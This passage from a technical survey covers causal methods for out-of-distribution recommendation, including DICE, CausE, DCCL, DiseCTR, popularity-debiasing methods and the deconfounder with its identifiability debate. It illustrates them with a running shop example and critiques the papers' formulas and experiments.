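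CausPref depends on having the right features. Ana and Ben both have low incomes, so if the shop records only income, CausPref can't tell them apart and will recommend them the same bag. It also can't adapt when Ana stops liking red, because it assumes a fixed link between features and liking. It requires the new combinations of users and items to have some chance of occurring in the training data, and it has trouble with hidden common causes, or confounders. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Invariant Cross-Domain Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, count it among the methods that assume there are no confounders, and propose using a language model to find some of them in users' written reviews.

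### CDCOR: borrowing from a second domain

Many platforms record few features, and for privacy reasons may not share the ones they have. In *Cross-Domain Causal Preference Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Li and Yang (2024) use latent features instead. Their method, CDCOR, assumes that the same people use two services, one with plenty of data and one with little. On Douban, a Chinese review site, for example, 2,106 users left 969,937 ratings of films but only 95,974 of books.

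CDCOR learns a vector of latent attributes for each user in each domain. An encoder turns this vector into preferences that the domains should share. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict which domain a set of preferences came from, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the remaining preferences should be common to both domains. They might include a liking for adventure stories, but not for special effects. CDCOR then learns a loop-free graph from latent attributes to shared preferences, with much the same penalties and rules as CausPref, and combines the result with preferences specific to books.

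Li and Yang ran a second set of tests on Tenrec, which combines videos and articles. They measured the hit ratio at 10, which is how often an item the user liked made the top ten when ranked against 99 random others. This is much easier than ranking a whole catalogue, so the numbers aren't comparable with the recalls above.

| Hit ratio at 10, Tenrec | IID | Shift in user activity | Shift in gender mix |
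|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural matrix factorisation | 0.624 | 0.544 | 0.589 |
| CausPref | 0.626 | 0.498 | 0.560 |
| DICE, a disentangling method | 0.699 | 0.607 | 0.660 |
| CDCOR without the graph | 0.667 | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| CDCOR without the second domain | 0.672 | 0.603 | 0.664 |
| CDCOR | 0.688 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

The graph and the extra data both help, but the graph helps more. The lead was smaller on Douban, where the test also favoured more active users, at 0.357 against 0.352 for the best alternative. CausPref does worse than plain matrix factorisation on both shifted Tenrec tests. This may be because it relies on recorded features, and gender is the only one in this dataset.

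Li and Yang's gender test, which they call "user attribute bias", changes the proportions of men and women, much as CausPref's tests change the mix of customers. No user's attributes change, so the test doesn't cover the example they use to introduce their method, a traveller whose income goes up. The shift is also mild, since CDCOR's score falls by only half a percent.

CDCOR could not account for Ana's raise. It infers its latent attributes from user identities and past interactions and does not take income as an input, so her attributes would stay the same until she bought something else and the shop retrained the model. It also has no information to transfer between the two services for a customer who uses only one.

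## Separating personal interest from popularity and conformity

DICE is designed to estimate how much of each click came from the user's own interest and how much from conformity, the tendency to follow other people. It was built to handle changes in what is popular, which the methods above mostly don't address. For example, if Ana buys the singer's blue bag during the month-long craze for it, ordinary matrix factorisation moves her vector towards blue, and the shop may keep offering her blue bags long after the craze ends. DICE doesn't need recorded user features or a second service, and it beat CDCOR on the unshifted Tenrec test.

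### What a click on a popular item is worth

In DICE's causal graph, interest and conformity both point to the click, which makes the click a collider, meaning a variable with two incoming arrows. The two causes may be independent in general, but they become correlated among cases where a click happened, because if one was absent, the other must have caused the click.

Suppose Ana buys a bag if she likes it, if conformity pulls her towards it, or both:

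| | Popular bag | Obscure bag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance that conformity pulls her towards it | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Chance that she buys it | 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37 |
| Chance that she likes it, given that she bought it | 0.30 / 0.72 = 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.37 = 0.81 |

Buying the obscure bag is much stronger evidence of Ana's taste than buying the popular one. But the first row assumes that she was equally likely to like either bag. If the popular bag sells well because it is well made, and she had a 70% chance of liking it before she bought it, the 0.42 becomes 0.80. The shop still learns little from her purchase, but it would be wrong to lower the bag's score.

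### How DICE splits a click

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, give every user and every item two vectors, one for interest and one for conformity. The score is the sum of two dot products:

$$s_{ui} = \langle u^{\text{int}}, i^{\text{int}}\rangle + \langle u^{\text{con}}, i^{\text{con}}\rangle.$$

A single popularity number per item would be simpler, but it would assume that popularity influences every user equally. In the researchers' example, a keen cyclist buys a best-selling bicycle for its tyres and speed, while an office worker buys it because it sells well.

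The log records clicks without the reasons for them, so DICE compares an item $i$ that the user clicked with an item $j$ that they did not, and sorts these pairs by popularity:

| | Conformity | Interest | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $O_1$: clicked item is more popular | $i$ higher | Unknown | $i$ higher |
| $O_2$: clicked item is less popular | $j$ higher | $i$ higher | $i$ higher |

If Ana buys an obscure red bag and passes over the blue one from television, the pair belongs to $O_2$. All three conditions would hold if the red bag had an interest score of 2 and a conformity score of 0.5, for a total of 2.5, and the blue bag had scores of 0 and 1.5, for a total of 1.5. These conditions are only probable, though, because DICE draws $j$ from the items without a recorded click, and Ana may never have seen some of them.

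Training turns each condition into a loss $\ell(x) = -\ln\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $x$ is the clicked item's score minus the other item's. The loss is 0.13 when the clicked item leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Writing $\Delta$ for these differences, the full objective is

$$\sum_{O_1\cup O_2}\ell(\Delta s) + \alpha\Big[\sum_{O_2}\ell(\Delta^{\text{int}}) + \sum_{O_1}\ell(\Delta^{\text{con}}) - \sum_{O_2}\ell(\Delta^{\text{con}})\Big] + \beta L_{\text{disc}}.$$

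The minus sign reverses the conformity condition for $O_2$. As printed, that term has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it by pushing the two conformity scores further apart. Swapping the two items inside $\ell$ instead would impose the same order and keep the term bounded below.

The last term, $L_{\text{disc}}$, keeps the two sets of vectors different. One option rewards the distance between them. This is crude because adding a constant to every conformity vector would increase the distance without removing any information. Another option penalises distance correlation, which measures whether items that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. The second option improved results by over 2% but more than doubled the training time.

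At first, DICE picks only unclicked items whose popularity differs from the clicked item's by a wide margin, because these are the clearest cases, and it gives the bracketed losses their full weight. After every pass through the data, it multiplies the margins and $\alpha$ by 0.9, so the comparisons become harder and the bracketed losses get less weight.

### Results on rebalanced data

The researchers tested DICE on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, keeping only five-star ratings as positive examples. They set aside 40% of these records, choosing each with a probability inversely related to the film's popularity. Half of this rebalanced sample became the test set, a quarter became the validation set, and a quarter joined the training data.

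These are the Recall@20 scores for versions built on matrix factorisation (MF) and on LightGCN, which builds each vector by averaging over neighbours in the graph of users and items:

| | MovieLens, MF | MovieLens, LightGCN | Netflix, MF | Netflix, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.112 | 0.103 |
| Best of four inverse-propensity methods | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.116 |
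| CausE | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| DICE | 0.163 | 0.181 | 0.126 | 0.142 |

DICE beat the best alternative by 12% to 23%, and it still led when the researchers removed the rebalanced records from training. The interest and conformity vectors also seem to capture roughly what they are named for. Recommendations from the conformity vectors alone overlapped by more than half with a list of the most popular films once the lists were longer than 40, while those from the interest vectors hardly overlapped with it.

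It is less clear that the separate vectors produce the gain. With randomly chosen unclicked items, DICE's recall on MovieLens fell to 0.127, slightly below plain matrix factorisation, whereas dropping the conformity loss made little difference to accuracy. Most films are obscure, so a random unclicked film is usually less popular than the clicked one, and training on such pairs rewards popularity. Choosing more popular films for comparison might therefore help an ordinary recommender too, but the researchers did not test plain matrix factorisation with DICE's choice of pairs.

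The test set also favours methods that discount popularity, because rebalancing removes ratings of a popular film whether it is popular because it is excellent or because of hype. The records still come from people who chose what to watch and rate, although the researchers liken the rebalanced data to the result of recommending films at random.

### CausE and DCCL

CausE takes a different approach, using a small amount of randomised data to correct what a model learns from the ordinary log. Bonner and Vasile (2017), in *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation*, learn two vectors for each item and minimise

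$$L(U\Theta_c, Y_c) + L(U\Theta_t, Y_t) + \Omega(\Theta_c) + \Omega(\Theta_t) + \Omega(\Theta_t-\Theta_c).$$

Here $U$ holds the user vectors, $\Theta_c$ the item vectors that fit the ordinary responses $Y_c$, and $\Theta_t$ the item vectors that fit the randomised responses $Y_t$. $L$ measures prediction error and $\Omega$ penalises large values, so the last term keeps an item's two vectors close to each other. Both vectors describe the same item under different ways of choosing who sees it, and neither represents conformity.

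Bonner and Vasile simulated the randomised data by rebalancing MovieLens and Netflix ratings, a procedure later used in the DICE paper. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. CausE reached 0.814 on MovieLens and 0.821 on Netflix, against 0.794 and 0.785 for the best alternative. These results came from predicting with $\Theta_c$. Predicting with $\Theta_t$ gave only 0.779 on MovieLens, which suggests that the small sample is more useful for constraining the main vectors than for replacing them.

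That success seems to conflict with the table above, where CausE does worse than no correction. The difference may be partly due to the task. Bonner and Vasile tested whether models could distinguish five-star ratings from lower ones among films that people had rated, whereas DICE's test ranks films across the catalogue. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) suggests another reason, which is that the tie between the two sets of vectors may be too strong when one sample is much smaller than the other.

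DCCL returns to DICE's split between interest and conformity but drops the sorting of pairs, which Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System*, say can add noise and make sparse data sparser still. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs of vectors together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. For each click in a training batch, the clicked item is the match and other users' items are the mismatches. The interest loss is

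$$-\frac1N\sum\log\frac{e^{-I_{\text{pop}}}\,e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+}+\sum e^{S^-}},$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the dot products for matches and mismatches, and $I_{\text{pop}}$ is the clicked item's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1. The conformity loss replaces $e^{-I_{\text{pop}}}$ with $1-e^{-I_{\text{pop}}}$ and leaves out mismatched items that are more popular than the clicked one.

The popularity weight is meant to make clicks on popular items count less towards interest and more towards conformity, but the printed formulas don't achieve this. Because the weight is inside the logarithm, it only adds a constant to the loss and doesn't affect how the vectors change. It would have to multiply the logarithm instead. As written, popularity affects training on these two losses only through the choice of mismatched items for conformity.

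DCCL raised matrix factorisation's hit ratio at 20 from 5.07% to 6.17% on Yelp and from 2.61% to 3.78% on short videos. DICE reached 5.17% and 2.65% on the same datasets. Without its conformity loss, DCCL still scored 5.61% and 3.49%, so about half of the gain on Yelp and three-quarters of the gain on short videos probably come from contrastive training in general.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, also tested DCCL against other methods for five days in the stage that picks candidate videos for its users. Compared with MACR, the best alternative in offline tests, which removes popularity's direct effect on the score, DCCL raised the share of shown videos that users watched past a set time by 7.4% and the share they liked by 42%, both in relative terms. Unpopular videos also benefited. Five days is too short, however, to show how DCCL copes with a lasting change in popularity.

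### DiseCTR: interest, exposure and clicks

Treating interest as a single thing is another simplification. A coupon may change how much Ana cares about price without changing her taste in colours. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Interest Network for Out-of-Distribution CTR Prediction*, a team that overlaps with DICE's, therefore divide interest into several parts. Their model, DiseCTR, predicts the click-through rate, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown to them. It starts from the factorisation

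$$P(Z,X,Y)=P(Z)\,P(X\mid Z)\,P(Y\mid X,Z).$$

$Z$ stands for the user's hidden interests, $X$ for the recorded features of the user and the displayed item, and $Y$ for the click. The second factor is an exposure mechanism, because the platform chooses what to show people based on what it has learned about their interests.

DiseCTR learns two distributions instead of these three factors. $P(Z\mid X)$ infers interests from features, and $P(Y\mid Z)$ predicts the click from interests alone. The first predicts a cause from its effect, like the reverse ordering of income and taste in the shop, so it can change whenever interests do. The factorisation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that most of DiseCTR will stay valid.

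The model works in three stages:

1. Four encoders each produce an interest vector from the features, using sparse attention so that each concentrates on a few of them.
2. A disentangler compares a clicked item with an unclicked one. It assumes that they share one interest, replaces both versions of that vector with their average, and leaves the others to explain the different responses. A penalty discourages the four vectors from pointing in similar directions.
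3. An aggregator weighs the four interests and predicts the click.

Suppose a user clicked a cheap phone and skipped a similar expensive one. The second stage should average interests such as brand and keep the difference in price. However, the rule as printed does the opposite and averages the *least* similar pair of vectors.

Three of the five tests changed how one feature relates to clicks. On Amazon, for instance, the researchers discarded clicks so that the click rate on cheap products fell from 60% in training to 20% in the test. In the other two, models trained on clicks had to predict likes.

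| AUC | Best alternative | DiseCTR |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, price | 0.674 | 0.676 |
| WeChat, video length | 0.839 | 0.853 |
| Kuaishou, video length | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| WeChat, clicks to likes | 0.688 | 0.707 |
| Kuaishou, clicks to likes | 0.764 | 0.765 |

Every model was first fine-tuned on 10% of the new data, so these scores measure how well the models adapt after a change has been noticed. DiseCTR did almost as well with only 1%. It also had an advantage over the other models in the first three tests, because the researchers specified which feature would change and reserved one of its interest vectors for that feature. They left out COR, saying it handles only changes in user features.

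The test on WeChat likes gives better evidence that dividing interest can help, because the model had no information about what would change. AUC rose from 0.691 with one interest to 0.707 with four, then fell to 0.687 with eight, which is worse than not dividing interest at all.

The researchers also tried removing price from the alternative models' inputs on Amazon, so that a change in its effect could not cause errors. All of these models became much less accurate. Price was still informative, and the models were more accurate when they relearned its effect than when they ran without price.

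### Should popularity be removed?

The same may be true of popularity. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, argue that some items are popular because they are better or match a current trend, and that such items deserve to be recommended more. In their causal graph, popularity is a confounder with two arrows. One runs to exposure, because recommenders favour popular items, and the other runs directly to the click. They want to remove the first effect from training and keep control of the second. Their target is

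$$P(C\mid do(U,I))=\sum_z P(C\mid U,I,z)\,P(z),$$

where $C$ is the click, $U$ the user, $I$ the exposed item and $z$ a level of popularity. An ordinary model in effect weights each level by $P(z\mid U,I)$, which reflects the old system's habit of showing popular items. Using $P(z)$ instead cuts the arrow from popularity to exposure.

The method models a click as a positive matching score times $m^{\gamma}$, where $m$ is the item's recent popularity and $\gamma$ sets how much popularity matters. The sum over $z$ then multiplies every matching score by the same constant, so the first version, PD, ranks items by the matching score alone. The second version, PDA, multiplies the matching score by a forecast of popularity.

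Suppose Ana's matching score is 1.5 for the red bag and 1 for the blue one, their popularities during the craze are 0.1 and 0.4, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. PD ranks red first. PDA scores red 0.47 and blue 0.63, so it recommends blue. Once blue's popularity falls back to 0.1, its score drops to 0.32 and PDA ranks red first again. PDA can follow a craze without changing Ana's matching scores, provided the shop can forecast when the craze will end.

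But following the craze still means recommending a bag that Ana may want only because others have it. TIDE, from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, tries to keep the effect of quality while dropping the effect of conformity. It assumes that quality is constant, whereas conformity depends on recent clicks. The score of item $i$ for user $u$ at time $t$ is

$$\hat y_{ui}^t=\tanh(q_i+c_i^t)\times\mathrm{softplus}(m_{ui}),\qquad c_i^t=\beta_i\sum_l e^{-|t-t_l|/\tau},$$

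where $q_i$ is quality, $m_{ui}$ is the personal match (softplus keeps it positive), and the sum runs over past clicks at times $t_l$. A click from a time $\tau$ ago counts for 37% of one made now. After training, TIDE-int sets conformity to zero and keeps quality, while TIDE-full keeps both.

The researchers trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. They tested predictions of which items users would click, and checked whether rankings of the items users had rated put the highly rated ones first.

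| | Clicks, Douban | Clicks, Amazon | Clicks, Ciao | Ratings, Douban | Ratings, Amazon | Ratings, Ciao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score* | *Recall@20* | *Recall@20* | *Recall@20* | *Precision@3* | *Precision@3* | *Precision@3* |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.442 | 0.694 | 0.549 |
| DICE | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.443 | 0.693 | 0.551 |
| PD | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.425 | 0.696 | 0.585 |
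| PDA | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.422 | 0.700 | 0.528 |
| TIDE-full | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.392 | 0.706 | 0.546 |
| TIDE-int | — | — | — | 0.465 | 0.718 | 0.587 |

Precision@3 is the share of the top three that users rated highly. DICE's large lead on rebalanced data disappears here, and DICE predicts clicks worse than plain matrix factorisation on Douban and Amazon. PDA predicts clicks better than PD on every dataset, so popularity helps predict what people will do next. But adding popularity back lowers PDA's Precision@3 a lot on Ciao, very little on Douban and not at all on Amazon.

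TIDE-int has the best precision on all three sets of ratings. When the researchers also removed quality from the trained model's score, precision fell to 0.393, 0.695 and 0.562, which is good evidence against discarding everything that makes an item popular. However, the learned quality values correlate only weakly with average ratings, with rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.13. Raw popularity correlates even less, at −0.06 to 0.04. TIDE's graph also has no variable for exposure, so if the shop kept one bag in its front window for years, TIDE would attribute the bag's steady sales to quality.

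These results don't show that one method is best, because the tests measure different things. A model that discounts popularity has an advantage when popularity is evened out in the test data, while one that favours popular items has an advantage when the test uses next month's clicks. Papers are often vague about which kind of performance they aim to improve. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that only a few mention the risk of missing obscure items that are relevant to the user.

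*Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Faruk and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing too much popularity is also a practical problem. It compares several corrections applied to LightGCN. On Yahoo! R3, whose test songs were chosen at random, plain LightGCN had an NDCG@20 of 0.063. Inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 0.058. PPAC, which models both an item's general popularity and its popularity among similar users, reached 0.064, and the paper's own method, DPAA, reached 0.066. MACR scored only 0.003, which is so low that poor tuning or failed training seems a more likely cause than the removal of popularity alone.

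Islam and colleagues then generated training clicks with different amounts of popularity bias, using KuaiRec data in which users had seen nearly every video. When the bias was mild, plain LightGCN often beat most of the corrections. DPAA gives less weight to links between users and items with very similar vectors, because popular items tend to produce such links. Its lead was modest when the bias was mild and widened as the bias grew.

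## Inferring hidden confounders from what users were shown

A platform can adjust for an item's popularity, which it can count, but not for a customer's income if it never asks about it. Propensity weights also fail when an unrecorded variable affects both exposure and response. The deconfounded recommender tries to infer such variables from the exposure records. If the shop uses income to decide which bags to show, customers with similar incomes will have seen similar bags, so the list of bags Ana saw is evidence of her income.

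### The deconfounded recommender

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, adapt the deconfounder, a general method that two of them had set out in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). They treat exposure to each item as a separate cause, and proceed in three steps:

1. They fit a factor model to the exposure records, where $a_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ was exposed to item $i$ and 0 otherwise. The model is $a_{ui} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\pi_u^\top\lambda_i)$, with a vector of non-negative numbers for each user and each item.
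2. They compute $\hat a_{ui} = \mathbb E[\pi_u^\top\lambda_i \mid \text{all exposures}]$, the exposure that the fitted model expects for that user and item. This is the substitute confounder.
3. They fit the rating model $y_{ui}(a) = \theta_u^\top\beta_i\cdot a + \gamma_u\hat a_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$ and rank items by its predictions for $a = 1$.

The first term in the rating model is ordinary matrix factorisation. The second lets a user's ratings depend on how likely the user was to come across the item. In the researchers' example, a film fan in a place where foreign films are hard to find has watched many westerns and two Korean dramas, which she loved. Matrix factorisation gives the dramas little weight because there are only two. The deconfounded recommender accounts for how unlikely she was to find them, and recommends more Korean dramas alongside the westerns.

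Rating data seldom record what people saw, so the researchers treat a user as exposed to a film if the user rated it. They also enter a zero for every unrated film. The vectors $\theta_u$ and $\beta_i$ drop out of the model for those entries, but $\gamma_u\hat a_{ui}$ does not, so the many zeros pull $\gamma_u$ towards zero and may weaken the correction.

The case for the method rests on correlations. A hidden variable that affects exposure to several items makes those exposures correlated. If a factor accounts for all the correlation, it should have captured that variable. The theorem assumes that no confounder affects exposure to only one item, that the Poisson model is correct, and that the number of items goes to infinity. Then

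$$\mathbb E[Y_{ui}(a)] = \mathbb E\big[\,\mathbb E[Y_{ui}(A_{ui}) \mid A_{ui}=a,\ \pi_u^\top\lambda_i]\,\big].$$

The left side is the average rating if the system set the exposure to $a$. The right side compares users with the same expected exposure and then averages over them, using only the log and the fitted model. The first assumption fails if a friend's tip both leads Ana to one particular bag and makes her like it. The tip affects only one exposure, so the factor model can't be used to infer it from correlations between exposures.

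In simulations with 5,000 users and 5,000 items, every method became less accurate as the confounding grew, but the deconfounded recommender lost less accuracy than matrix factorisation or inverse propensity weighting. However, it had an advantage because the exposures came from a truncated version of the Poisson model it fits, while inverse propensity weighting used propensities that depended only on the rating.

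The researchers also tested the methods on two MovieLens datasets, averaging the error film by film so that obscure films counted as much as popular ones. On the smaller dataset, probabilistic matrix factorisation had a mean squared error of 2.93, which fell to 2.61 with propensity weights and 2.55 with the inferred confounders. On the larger one, propensity weighting did better than the inferred confounders for one of the three base models, with an error of 2.20 against 2.33.

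### One log, many answers

Working out who is probably rich doesn't tell the shop whether rich people like a bag. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*, illustrate the problem with a small example. In shop terms, let $z=1$ for a high earner, let $a$ be a particular selection of bags, and let $r=1$ if the customer likes one specific bag in it. The shop knows three numbers:

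- $p(z=1)=0.5$, so half of all customers are high earners.
- $p(z=1\mid a)=0.2$, so of every 100 customers who saw this selection, 20 are high earners.
- $p(r=1\mid a)=0.6$, so 60 of those 100 like the bag.

The shop wants to know what share of *all* its customers would like the bag if it showed everyone this selection. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of the 100 who are high earners and like the bag, and $p_{01}$ the share who are low earners and like it. The answer is

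$$0.5\times\frac{p_{01}}{0.8}+0.5\times\frac{p_{11}}{0.2}.$$

Since $p_{01}+p_{11}=0.6$, this simplifies to $0.375+1.875\,p_{11}$. But the log doesn't contain $p_{11}$, which could be anything from 0 to 0.2:

| High earners who like the bag (of 20) | Low earners who like it (of 80) | Share of all customers who would like it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 12 | 48 | 60% |
| 20 | 40 | 75% |

All three rows fit the log perfectly. Zhang and colleagues report a range of 0 to 0.1 for $p_{11}$ and 0.33 to 0.78 for the answer, but their own formulas give 0 to 0.2 and 0.375 to 0.75. Their conclusion still stands because the corrected range includes values above and below 0.5, so the shop can't tell whether most customers would like the bag. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

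*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) makes this argument and proves a general version. Even if the factor model is unique, the data don't identify the effect of setting all the causes unless it equals the plain average in the log or we restrict how the outcome depends on the causes and the confounder. In D'Amour's experiment with six binary causes and 15,000 records, adding a weak training penalty that normally does little harm could move the estimate to any point in the range.

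A larger catalogue could make the list of exposures long enough to reveal a customer's income exactly, but in the example this would widen the range. If the selection shows that all 100 customers are low earners, the log contains no data on how high earners would respond to it, and the range grows to 0.3–0.8. This violates overlap, the condition that every kind of user has some chance of every exposure under study.

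In *Comment* (2019), D'Amour remains sceptical of using the deconfounder to get a single answer but thinks its assumptions could be useful in sensitivity analysis, which reports how far the answer could vary. In *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020), Grimmer, Knox and Stewart find that the deconfounder converges to the right answer only in special cases, and that ordinary regression on the causes needs weaker assumptions.

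### Wang and Blei's reply

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object that a factor can make the exposures independent without capturing the confounder. In one of their counterexamples, adapted here to the shop, half the customers are fussy. The shop shows each fussy customer exactly one of two bags, picked at random, and shows everyone else both or neither with equal probability. Across all customers, exposures to the two bags are uncorrelated, so a factor model would not detect fussiness, even though it affects both exposures and the ratings.

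Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, respond by tightening the assumptions. They require that a single variable both makes the exposures independent and removes the confounding, and that the exposures determine its value exactly. The fussy customers don't meet these conditions. Ogburn and colleagues agree that a factor model would then control for confounding, but find this unsurprising. They add that the original theorems now fail, because the proofs compare people who have the same exposures but different values of the confounder, and no such people can exist. Wang and Blei acknowledge that overlap fails for the full set of causes and say that their theorems rely on further technical assumptions to handle this.

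The reply is stronger for questions about one item, which is what a recommender usually faces. The shop wants to know how Ana would rate the red bag, and rarely needs the effect of replacing everything she has seen. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Multiple Causes*, prove that the data can identify the effects of *some* of the causes, because the others provide information about the confounder. The proof requires that some function of those other causes does not affect the outcome, and that the causes carry enough information about the confounder. Wang and Blei see no conflict with D'Amour's result, which is about setting all the causes at once.

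The bag example shows why this matters. Suppose a customer's opinion of the bag may depend on income but not on which other bags the shop showed. Let $h$ and $l$ be the shares of high and low earners who like it. The original selection gives

$$0.2h+0.8l=0.6.$$

Other customers saw the same bag as part of a different selection. If 80% of them are high earners and 30% like the bag, they give a second equation,

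$$0.8h+0.2l=0.3.$$

The only solution is $h=0.2$ and $l=0.7$, so 45% of all customers would like the bag. The range has shrunk to a single number with no data beyond the exposures and ratings. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption about other items in their problem setup but don't use it in their example.

*Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the effects are identifiable if fewer than about half of the causes linked to the confounder affect the outcome and the exposure model meets some further conditions. Nobody needs to know which causes affect the outcome. A recommender easily satisfies the first condition if exposure to one item doesn't affect the ratings of other items.

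That is often doubtful for real items. People may think less of a bag after seeing a better one, and their rating of a sequel may depend on whether they watched the first film. Exposures can also cause other exposures, as when a platform suggests the sequel because someone watched the first film. A factor model would then attribute the resulting correlation to a hidden trait of the user. Imai and Jiang (2019) call this an important limitation in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply*, Wang and Blei (2019) advise against using the deconfounder when causes affect one another, as they do in time series, which include most recommender logs.

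### A proxy supplies the missing equation

The shop can also get the second equation from a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. Past spending can stand in for income. Suppose 20 of the 100 customers who saw the original selection were big spenders in the past. Of those 20, 16 are high earners and 6 like the bag. If spending has no effect of its own on whether someone likes the bag, then $0.8h+0.2l=0.3$. This is the same equation as before, so the answer is again 45%, whereas the shop would have expected 60% from the log alone.

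This approach is known as proximal causal inference. As *ProximalFM* (2026) explains, the standard version uses two proxies for the confounder. One may also be directly related to exposure, and the other may also directly affect the outcome. With $w$ as the outcome-side proxy, $x$ the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $u$ the confounder, the method looks for a "bridge" function $h$ that satisfies

$$f(y\mid u,x)=\int h(w,y,x)\,f(w\mid u)\,dw.$$

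The bridge translates the confounder's effect on the proxy into its effect on the outcome, so the analyst does not have to infer $u$ for any user. Finding the bridge requires solving an integral equation, which is hard when the proxies have many dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues' method, iDCF (identifiable deconfounder), needs only one proxy, because it also uses the correlations among exposures to many items. Its central theorem comes from Miao and colleagues, who distinguish their approach from standard proximal inference for this reason. The theorem has two steps. The first is to find any joint distribution of exposures and confounder that fits the exposure records, given the proxy $w$. The second is to solve

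$$p(r\mid a,w)=\int p(r\mid a,z)\,p(z\mid a,w)\,dz$$

for $p(r\mid a,z)$. This is the general form of the two equations for $h$ and $l$, with one equation for each value of $w$. Averaging the solution over the distribution of $z$ gives the causal answer.

### How iDCF works

In the first stage, iDCF infers the confounder with an identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE. It works much like the autoencoder in COR, but it reconstructs the user's exposures $a_u$, and its starting distribution for the hidden variables isn't the same for everyone. Two networks compute the mean and variance of that distribution from the user's proxy $w_u$, so big spenders start with a different expected income from everyone else. Training maximises

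$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(a_u\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a_u,w_u)\,\|\,p(z\mid w_u)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's guess about the confounder. As in COR, the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second is a penalty, which here keeps the guess close to what the proxy suggests.

The second stage predicts ratings from the inferred confounder:

$$\hat r_{ui}=e_u^\top e_i+z_u^\top c_i+b_u+b_i.$$

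Here $e_u$ and $e_i$ are the usual user and item vectors, $c_i$ describes how the confounder affects ratings of item $i$, and $b_u$ and $b_i$ allow for generous raters and well-liked items. During training, iDCF samples $z_u$ from the distribution the encoder outputs. For recommendations, it uses the mean of that distribution, which gives the same result as averaging the predictions because the formula is linear in $z_u$.

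To predict for Ana, the theorem's formula averages over the incomes of people with her level of spending, whereas the released method also uses her own exposures. That makes sense for making recommendations to Ana specifically, but the result is a different quantity from the one in the theorem.

The formula is also close to ordinary matrix factorisation. The vector $e_u$ can already represent any lasting trait of the user, including income. In effect, iDCF adds a few user coordinates that it learns from exposures and the proxy instead of from ratings. These coordinates should therefore be most useful for users who have rated too few items for $e_u$ to be accurate.

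### What the proxy and the exposures must satisfy

The theorem relies on three assumptions beyond the usual ones of causal inference. One of them, *exclusion*, means that the proxy adds no information about the rating once we know a user's confounder and exposures. Past spending would violate exclusion if people became harder to please after buying an expensive bag, whatever their income. Age and gender are also risky proxies because they may affect taste directly.

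The proxy that Zhang and colleagues suggest, the average price of a user's recent purchases, also depends on the exposures. Ana can only buy what the shop shows her, so if it shows her cheap bags, her average will be low even if she is rich. This violates the assumption in the first stage of iDCF that the proxy and the exposures are related only through the confounder.

*Equivalence* means that the exposure records determine how the confounder and the exposures vary together, up to a relabelling such as swapping "high" and "low". It fails if there are more hidden confounders than items. A more likely problem in practice is that one exposure may lead to another, as with a film and its sequel. If the same people watch both films, they may share a taste for the series, or the first film may have led the platform to show them the second. Both explanations can fit the exposure records, but they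 imply different confounders. Miao and colleagues note that factor models generally fail this condition when exposures affect one another or when a confounder affects only one exposure, though some other models can handle both.

*Completeness* means that any variation in the confounder shows up in the proxy. In the shop, it fails if, among customers who saw the same selection, big spenders have the same mix of incomes as everyone else, because the two equations are then identical. It also fails if the proxy is too coarse. With low, middle and high incomes but only two levels of spending, the shop has two equations for three unknown rates. Analysts can check completeness within a specific model, but Miao and colleagues cite a proof that it cannot be tested in general.

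Later work on recommenders has focused on poor proxies. *A Novel Generative Model with Causality Constraint for Mitigating Biases* (2025) argues that the proxies in real datasets are often too weak for iVAE-based methods, and uses these proxies only to guide the shape of the inferred confounder. *Mitigating Dual Latent Confounding Biases in Recommender Systems* (2024) treats confounders that have proxies separately from those without.

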